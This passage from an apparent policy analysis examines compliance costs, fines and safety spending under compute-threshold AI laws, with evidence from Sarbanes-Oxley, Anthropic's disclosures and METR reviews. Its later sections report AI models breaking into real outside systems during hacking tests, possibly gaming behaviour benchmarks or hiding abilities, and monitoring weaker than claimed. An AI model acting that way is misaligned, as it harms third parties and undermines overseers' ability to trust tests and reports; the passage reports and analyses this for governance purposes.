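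Fixed costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI progress will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and proposes that certain rules take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. If automation cut the fixed part of the example from $15 million to $5 million, the elasticity for the smallest run would rise from 0.14 to 0.33. But the developer would spend less at every size, so a higher elasticity doesn't by itself mean more safety effort.

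### Evidence from accounting law

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, provides better data because thousands of companies have had to comply. Managers of a public company must assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also give an opinion on that assessment. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares (their "public float") don't need the auditor's opinion, nor do some larger companies that are young or have little revenue.

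Larger companies spend more on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, but less as a share of revenue. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), by the congressional audit office GAO, cites a survey of more than 500 respondents in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue had average internal compliance costs of $1 million to $1.3 million, and those with more than $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. If the cost is $1 million at $1 billion in revenue and $1.8 million at $10 billion, the elasticity of cost with respect to revenue is about 0.26. GAO found a starker difference in 2006, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*: companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion.

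In GAO's sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid auditors to check their controls early, and they rose by only $47,000 the year after. Larger companies pay higher audit fees anyway, so GAO separately controlled for revenue and found that companies without the exemption paid 19 percent more. The sample doesn't represent all US companies, but the pattern is what one would expect if costs jump when a company crosses a threshold.

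Costs can also rise even when the company and the written rule barely change. One member of a company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the demands of the board that inspects auditors, but the board said its standard had not changed since 2007 and that it still applied the standard in the same way. The EU's AI Office could similarly raise costs if it gradually interpreted words like "appropriate" more strictly.

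Higher audit spending gave only partial warning of unreliable accounts. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had criticised the internal controls of 34 percent of these companies during the period of the false accounts or the year before, and had given the other 66 percent favourable opinions. Illinois's auditors will be checking compliance in a much newer field than financial auditing.

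Evaluation costs for AI may grow faster with size than accounting costs do, because an auditor checks known procedures, while the developer of a frontier model has to look for abilities that nobody has seen before.

### Staying below the threshold

A company can also respond to a size threshold by staying under it. To detect this, economists look for "bunching", an unusually large number of companies just below a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching below three US thresholds for public float: $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They found none in years when a threshold wasn't in force. Companies near a threshold mostly shrank their float by replacing shares with debt, without changing how they ran the business.

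This behaviour can be used to estimate the cost of complying. Too much debt is expensive, so a company will distort its finances to avoid the rules only if complying would cost more. When the two costs are equal, measuring the cost of the distortion also gives the cost of the rules. Ewens and colleagues used this method to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value over time. They found that the burden falls disproportionately on small companies because much of the cost is fixed. Columbia Business School gives slightly different figures for the research, 4.3 percent for the median company and 1.2 to 1.8 percent near certain thresholds.

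*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found less avoidance: no bunching below $75 million before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a modest amount in 2003–2009 and almost none in 2010–2015. According to the paper, this casts doubt on claims that the rules are as burdensome as critics say, but bunching alone can't measure compliance costs because the cost of managing float is unobservable. Both studies suggest that some companies avoid a threshold when doing so is cheap.

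Avoiding a compute threshold is usually a bigger sacrifice than swapping shares for debt, because less training generally means a weaker model. But a developer planning a run 5 percent above the threshold could drop the excess and lose very little. The incentive to do this should be strongest near the EU's threshold, where training runs are cheaper. A 10^25 FLOP run costs $12 million to $56 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. The Future Society's estimate of about €1 million for compliance would be 2 to 9 percent of that, and the example's $15 million would be at least a quarter. A small European developer would have good reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In California, a company that has already trained one model above 10^26 FLOP can't escape the law by making the next one smaller.

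Bunching would be hard to detect in AI because few models are near either threshold, and outside estimates of their training compute are often too rough to show which side they are on.

### Fines

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover only above €500 million. WSGR Data Advisor notes that a provider can also be fined for refusing the Commission access to a model or supplying inaccurate information.

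Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that lawmakers had cut this maximum from $10 million, and called the result much more lenient than SB 1047. Business groups still considered $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

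SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. These fines would have applied only when a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a late report alone wouldn't have triggered them.

New York moved in stages from fines based on compute costs to fixed dollar amounts. The draft that Rinehart examined in June 2025 set fines of 5 percent of compute costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The version the legislature passed that month replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December, her office announced caps of $1 million and $3 million. Illinois modelled its act closely on SB 53, so its fines are probably fixed sums too.

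CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law.

To compare the fines, suppose that a developer has a worldwide turnover of $30 billion. This is realistic, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the tens of billions of dollars.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | After a $500 million run | After a $4,500 million run |
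|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, as signed | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York, earlier draft | 5%, then 15% of compute cost | $25 million, then $75 million | $225 million, then $675 million |
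| SB 1047 | 10%, then 30% of compute cost | $50 million, then $150 million | $450 million, then $1,350 million |

*For a developer with $30 billion in turnover. Where there are two amounts, the second is for repeat violations. The percentages of compute cost treat the whole cost of the run as compute.*

Only SB 1047 and the early New York draft link the fine to the model. The EU's maximum fine rises with the company's turnover. A conglomerate with $300 billion in turnover could be fined up to $9 billion over a model just above the threshold, while a start-up with a far larger model and no revenue would face at most €15 million. In practice, turnover and model size often rise together, because companies need a lot of money to train very large models.

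A fine linked to training cost would be small for a company that cheaply distils a dangerous model from someone else's. It would also leave out the experiments and research that make up most of a developer's compute spending.

### Fines compared with the cost of delay

A developer that must choose between finishing its tests and releasing on time will compare the expected fine with the cost of waiting. There seems to be no published estimate of that cost, so this example again uses invented figures. Suppose a new model would increase the developer's $30 billion annual turnover by 10 percent, or $3 billion a year. Each day's delay then costs about $8.2 million in revenue. Some of that revenue may only be postponed, and the developer saves the cost of serving customers in the meantime. But if a competitor releases first, some customers may leave for good.

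On these figures, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is worth about three hours of delay, and the EU's maximum about 110 days. SB 1047's fine for a first offence would have been worth six days after the $500 million run and 55 days after the $4.5 billion run. The 55 days is likely too high, because the larger model would probably earn more. If revenue grew in proportion to training costs, SB 1047's fine would have stayed at six days, while SB 53's would be worth less and less delay as models grew.

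If the Code's suggested 20 business days of testing delayed the release by four weeks, the developer would lose about $230 million in revenue, 13 times the $17.5 million compliance bill in the worked example. The fine alone would justify waiting only if the developer expected at least a one-in-four chance of the EU's maximum fine. Developers have a reason to start testing during training, because doing so can reduce the delay.

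Delay could be the largest cost of compliance, because the revenue lost grows with a model's commercial value. But that lost revenue doesn't pay for tests or safeguards, so an estimate of compliance costs that includes it could rise steeply with scale even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

SB 53's fine gives a developer more reason to file its reports than to keep an expensive promise, such as holding back a model that fails a test. One violation could cost about as much as the top of Rinehart's estimate for a year's compliance with the New York draft, so a developer has little to gain by not filing. But holding back a model for four weeks would cost more than the fines for 200 violations.

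If a fifth of the new model's extra revenue came from the EU, a Commission order withdrawing the model from that market would cost the developer $600 million a year while it lasted, and more if customers left altogether. Unlike a fine based on turnover, this loss depends on how well that model sells.

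## What developers spend on safety and whether the laws raised it

In the most direct measurement of a developer's safety effort, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026. One week can't show a trend, and the figure doesn't separate work Anthropic did because of a law from work it would have done anyway. The dates of the developers' frameworks are better evidence of what the laws changed. The biggest developers had frameworks before the legal duties began, but some changed or added to theirs at about that time.

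### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their safety budgets, so the disclosure was voluntary.

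The estimate covers 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It is a share of research and development compute, which presumably excludes the compute used to serve customers and to run filters and monitors while Claude answers them. A compute share also leaves out salaries, lawyers and most security work. Of the five kinds of safety effort, it best captures research, and it probably includes some evaluations.

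Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). That share could be much smaller than safety's share of researchers. If one researcher in five worked on safety, and each used a quarter as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety would account for about 6 percent of compute.

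This problem should shrink as AI does more of the research, because AI systems use compute to do that work. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The share also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can advance capabilities too. Two developers with identical projects could therefore report quite different shares.

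Measuring safety's share of compute over a single week adds another source of error. Suppose a developer always uses 6 units of compute for safety work and normally uses 100 for all its research, including safety. If a big training run raises the total to 150, the safety share falls to 4 percent. If the total drops to 70 between runs, the share rises to 8.6 percent. Comparing those two weeks could suggest that safety effort had more than doubled, even though the compute used for it had stayed the same.

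Regular figures on safety spending would help show whether the laws raised it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute, with safety research as a separate category, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements such as compute use.

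Anthropic's figures on oversight give some idea of its spending on safeguards, which the 6 percent may not include. One system checks AI agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. The automated checks use more compute as agents do more work, but the number of human reviews could stay at about 50 a week.

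### What the share is worth in dollars

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. For 2025, Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60 percent.

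If research and development took between 60 and 73 percent of the $8.945 billion, 6 percent of that share is about $320 million to $390 million for the half-year. This estimate assumes that the July week was typical of the six months before it, and that an hour of chip time costs the same whoever uses it.

Anthropic's $320 million to $390 million in safety spending is roughly 200 times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model, and about 20 times the $17.5 million in the earlier worked example. The laws may still add to Anthropic's spending, because much of that money probably goes to research, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code requires, while the compliance figures are mostly for evaluations and paperwork.

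*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and scale faster. Anthropic also warns that future US rules on dealings with China could bring new compliance obligations. Losing ground to rivals could cost far more than the tests and reports that rules require.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company seeking investors has good reason to do that, so the filing's tone is weak evidence about what Anthropic will spend on safety.

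### How fast safety effort has to grow

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Safety spending would have had to grow at the same rate, about 12 percent a month, to stay constant as a share of those costs.

Maintaining safety's share of research compute may have been even harder. Gan finds that at least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, didn't go to serving paying customers. If those minimums are close to the true figures, and the 2025 figure also holds for the first half of that year, this spending grew about 4.5-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. A safety allotment that started at 6 percent of it and doubled over the same period would have fallen to 2.7 percent.

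Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the same two periods, from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion. If its safety budget had kept pace with compute, Anthropic could truthfully report either that safety spending was stable relative to compute or that it had fallen by nearly three-quarters as a share of revenue.

If a developer devotes a constant share of its compute to safety, the amount still grows as its total compute grows. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a fixed 5 percent share provides twice as much compute for safety after half a year. Whether that is enough depends on how much more safety work the newer models need.

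The required growth may eventually slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total. Once the leading developers hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry can make. But Anthropic's plans show no sign of a slowdown. It has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*).

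### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and publication counts

Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures include safety research but don't separate it out. The safety share also depends on which total it is measured against. If OpenAI had spent a constant 6 percent of its research compute on safety, the safety share of all its compute would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent because it was serving more customers.

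In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge didn't cover compute acquired later, it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. If its total compute had grown tenfold, the pledge would have equalled 2 percent of it.

Another approach is to count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's index of papers, all through the end of 2025. A language model classified each item as safety or non-safety work by its title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

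The Anthropic result is surprising given the company's reputation, but it may not reflect a change in research. The people who build its products may have started to publish more, a possibility acknowledged in the article. Comparing the companies is even harder because a post on a company's front page is much more significant than an entry in an index of papers.

All three companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret and reputational reasons to publicise their safety work, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their effort. If competition makes them more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of publications will rise even if they do no more safety work. Counting publications also gives a short essay the same weight as a year-long experiment. The article recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*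 (2026), in which reviewers grade the companies, as a much better comparison.

### What a before-and-after comparison could show

The EU's duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In its filing, Anthropic compares the first half of 2025, which came before both dates, with the first half of 2026, which came after both.

If Anthropic's safety compute grew fourfold between those periods, that would be weak evidence that the laws raised it, because total compute costs grew 3.8-fold. Safety compute would have grown only about 4 percent more than it needed to keep a constant share of the total. If research compute did grow 4.5-fold, the safety share of research compute would have fallen.

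If the laws had a modest effect, it would also be almost impossible to detect. If they had added the $17.5 million from the worked example, the increase would be about 5 percent of Anthropic's estimated safety compute for the half-year. Safety compute growing 12 percent a month would rise by that much in about two weeks without any new law.

Revenue is probably the most serious confounder. Williams gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. A company growing this fast can afford to spend more on everything, including safety. Its customers also change. Whatever the law requires, a bank that lets Claude work inside its systems will ask for evidence that the model won't leak data or take unauthorised actions.

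Incidents are another confounder. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in July 2026, just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. If either company spent more on containing its models that autumn, it could have been responding to the regulator, the incidents or both.

Companies also knew the laws were coming. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect. Any developer that prepared early would have raised its spending before the laws took effect, so a before-and-after comparison would understate their effect. GAO found that companies about to lose their exemption from Sarbanes-Oxley audits prepared early in this way.

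Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones would remove some of these problems, but the uncovered ones are mostly smaller or Chinese, and differ in revenue, customers and access to chips. It might work better to compare types of safety spending within one company, with safety research as a rough control because the laws don't require it. If spending on the safety work they do require jumped relative to research soon after a duty began, that would suggest the law caused the increase. It wouldn't be proof, since more capable models need longer evaluations anyway.

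### Which frameworks changed when the duties began

Safety frameworks are easier to date than safety budgets, and their dates mostly suggest that the laws did not originally prompt them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first framework that February, and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft.

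That was six months before the EU's duties began and seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The prospect of regulation could still have played a part, since some companies may have hoped that voluntary frameworks would prevent or shape stricter laws.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer that was late to adopt a safety framework. It missed its own deadline to finish the framework within three months of the February draft. The full version came out in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and a few weeks after xAI agreed to sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The timing suggests that the law helped, although xAI had already promised the framework voluntarily and might have finished it anyway.

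Google signed the Code in summer 2025, and that September Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to cover. The change matches the new requirement, which is better evidence of the Code's influence than timing alone. But Google DeepMind had already revised its framework in February 2025 and might have added manipulation without the Code.

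In December 2025, Anthropic published the separate compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than the company's main policy. Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, so the document very likely would not exist without the law. It added paperwork, but there is no sign that it involved additional testing.

### Two developers under the same law

Under the formula for additional spending, the same law can affect companies very differently. Suppose a law requires $15 million of evaluations and $2 million of paperwork. A developer that already spends $40 million on evaluations and $1 million on paperwork would spend only $1 million more, all of it on paperwork.

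Another developer has no framework, spends $3 million on evaluations and does no safety paperwork. The law adds $12 million of evaluations and $2 million of paperwork for this company. That total is 14 times what the law adds for the first company, even though both have the same duties.

This holds only if the law sets the requirement, as the EU's Code comes fairly close to doing. Under SB 53, the second developer could promise only the $3 million of evaluations it already does, in which case the law would add only the $2 million of paperwork. The difference between the EU's approach and California's therefore matters most for the developers with the most room to improve.

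Anthropic resembles the first developer, and it also has a legal reason to spend on safety that is unrelated to compute thresholds. Anthropic explains on the filing's opening pages that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty doesn't set a budget, but it helps the company justify spending that doesn't pay for itself. Among the large developers, xAI in early 2025 looks closer to the second developer, though its lack of a finished framework doesn't prove that it did little testing.

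### Stopping developers from cutting back

A law that does not raise safety spending today may still prevent cuts later. The voluntary baseline, V, depends partly on what competitors do, but the formula treats it as fixed.

Suppose two rivals each spend $50 million on evaluations, but each would cut to $10 million to release models sooner if the other did. The law requires each to spend $40 million. While both spend $50 million, neither has to spend more to comply. If one cuts, it must still spend $40 million, so the other has less reason to follow. If both cut to the minimum, each spends $30 million more than it would have without the law. The law might also prevent the cuts, because neither company gains much time by cutting only $10 million. In that case the law would keep spending at $50 million, even though a measurement at any date would show R below V.

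Anthropic has taken a similar view. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists as a goal that AI safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law". According to Mowshowitz, the company makes clear in its stock market filing that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If even a developer that wants to move more slowly won't do so alone, competition is limiting voluntary safety effort, and a rule that binds every developer could raise it.

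Some developers have retreated from voluntary commitments. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never come close to giving its safety team the 20 percent of compute it had pledged, and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. No compute-threshold law required the company to keep its promise. SB 53 might have done so, but only if OpenAI had put the pledge in its framework.

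OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that only requires companies to follow their own frameworks would allow this.

In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months, TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company argued that stopping training would help nobody if its competitors carried on. SB 53 didn't prevent the change. Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with the law, so California could probably never have enforced the pledge. Competition weakened a safety commitment in this case, which is consistent with the argument.

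The EU's Code did better in one case, at least in what it requires. In the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle it through its other policies. The Code came out three months later, and OpenAI signed it. OpenAI therefore has to assess its largest models in the EU for harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, whatever its own framework covers. While it remains a signatory, it can't drop that work just because a competitor has.

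## Whether compliance work reduces risk

Compliance work could reduce risk in four ways. Evaluations could find problems before a model's release, published documents could let outsiders check a developer's claims, liability could hold a developer to its commitments, and regulators could learn from incident reports what to require next. Nobody seems to have measured whether a compute-threshold law has made a catastrophe less likely. The available evidence is about the steps in between, and it is strongest for outside checking, much of which is voluntary. The closest thing to a controlled test of such laws comes from state laws that required factories to plan how to pollute less. Those laws reduced pollution, but apparently for only about six years.

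### Testing before release

An evaluation reduces risk only if it can catch a dangerous flaw and the developer acts on the result, and the reduction is due to the law only if the developer wouldn't have run the test anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests catch half of the dangerous flaws in a developer's models, that the developer fixes the flaw or holds back the model in 60 percent of those cases, and that a fifth of this testing happens only because of the law. If all flaws are equally dangerous, the law removes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of the risk. Spending more on tests so that they catch 60 percent of flaws would raise this to 7.2 percent. Acting on every result of the original tests would raise it to 10 percent.

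Test results sometimes change how a company releases a model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with the safeguards for a "High" rating in hacking ability, although the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But critics soon argued that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it had promised.

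Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

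Anthropic's own tests went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during hacking evaluations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

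Tests can also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to be useful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour, which weakens tests of a model's intentions. A developer could therefore spend more on evaluations every year and learn less from them.

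Cotra reports that after the summer's break-ins, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. This suggests that developers will slow down when they are worried enough, but it is weak evidence that required testing prevents break-ins, because the companies were responding to ones that had already happened.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. It assesses several threats, including misalignment, which is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

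The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the chain of claims behind that rating. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour in all situations. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so there Anthropic relies partly on monitoring, restricted computing environments and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.

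Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might be better at hiding abilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, in which case a safety budget that rises smoothly with compute could be adequate for one model and far too small for the next.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

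Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

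If METR is right, Anthropic's safety spending isn't the main thing keeping this risk low, and the main reason for reassurance will no longer apply as models become more capable. Anthropic could then spend the same share of its compute on safety every year while its argument that its models are safe got weaker.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but outsiders can't know whether a company with a veto has blocked other reviews.

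METR had much more access when it examined another section of the same report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones.

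METR's greater access didn't give the public more information, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

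Outside reviews seem to change what companies publish. In March, METR (2026) released reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of part of another risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic also changed how it trains or monitors its models.

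### Did the law require any of this?

No compute-threshold law seems to have required Anthropic to publish the August report or to let METR review it. The company writes these reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Its framework for complying with SB 53, which Nathan Calvin criticised, is separate and weaker. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside scrutiny voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that they and Anthropic use internally.

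The work behind the August report may still help Anthropic meet legal duties, because the company could reuse much of the analysis in its confidential summaries for California and its Model Reports under the EU's Code.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers voluntary reports. Its good-faith exception should protect honest mistakes, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to publish less, since the company can't mislead anyone by withholding a report the law doesn't require.

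Anthropic still published a good deal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several disclosures, including that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored, unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months. A company that discloses only what the law requires would probably have withheld some of this, leaving outsiders less to criticise.

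### How well the published frameworks score

Researchers began grading safety frameworks before the laws required such frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The rubric is intended for governments, academics and civil society to use.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100 percent if it covered the subject to the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring,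 and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
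| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

*Selected scores from Stelling and colleagues.*

The last row is the most useful for policy. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. A regulator could therefore ask for much stronger frameworks and, if companies called them impractical, point to one that had already made the same promise. The 39 percent for analysing risks suggests that the best practices for this may not exist yet.

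The companies received some of their lowest scores on the commitments an outsider would most want to check. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that others could verify. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, and METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate on a closely related subject. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

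Because companies publish their frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could also see them weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped that commitment and the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, already exceeded those thresholds in hacking tests. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, while the third referred only to "historical rates". Public scrutiny didn't stop either company, but both made their changes before SB 53 took effect. The law now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change.

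The scores measure what companies write, which may not reflect what they do. A company would score badly if it tested carefully but wrote a short framework, or if it promised little because it took its promises seriously. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

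Another problem with using these scores to judge SB 53 is that Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's main policy rather than the compliance framework it wrote for California. They chose the main policy because it was more comprehensive, so the framework would presumably have scored lower than 34 percent.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

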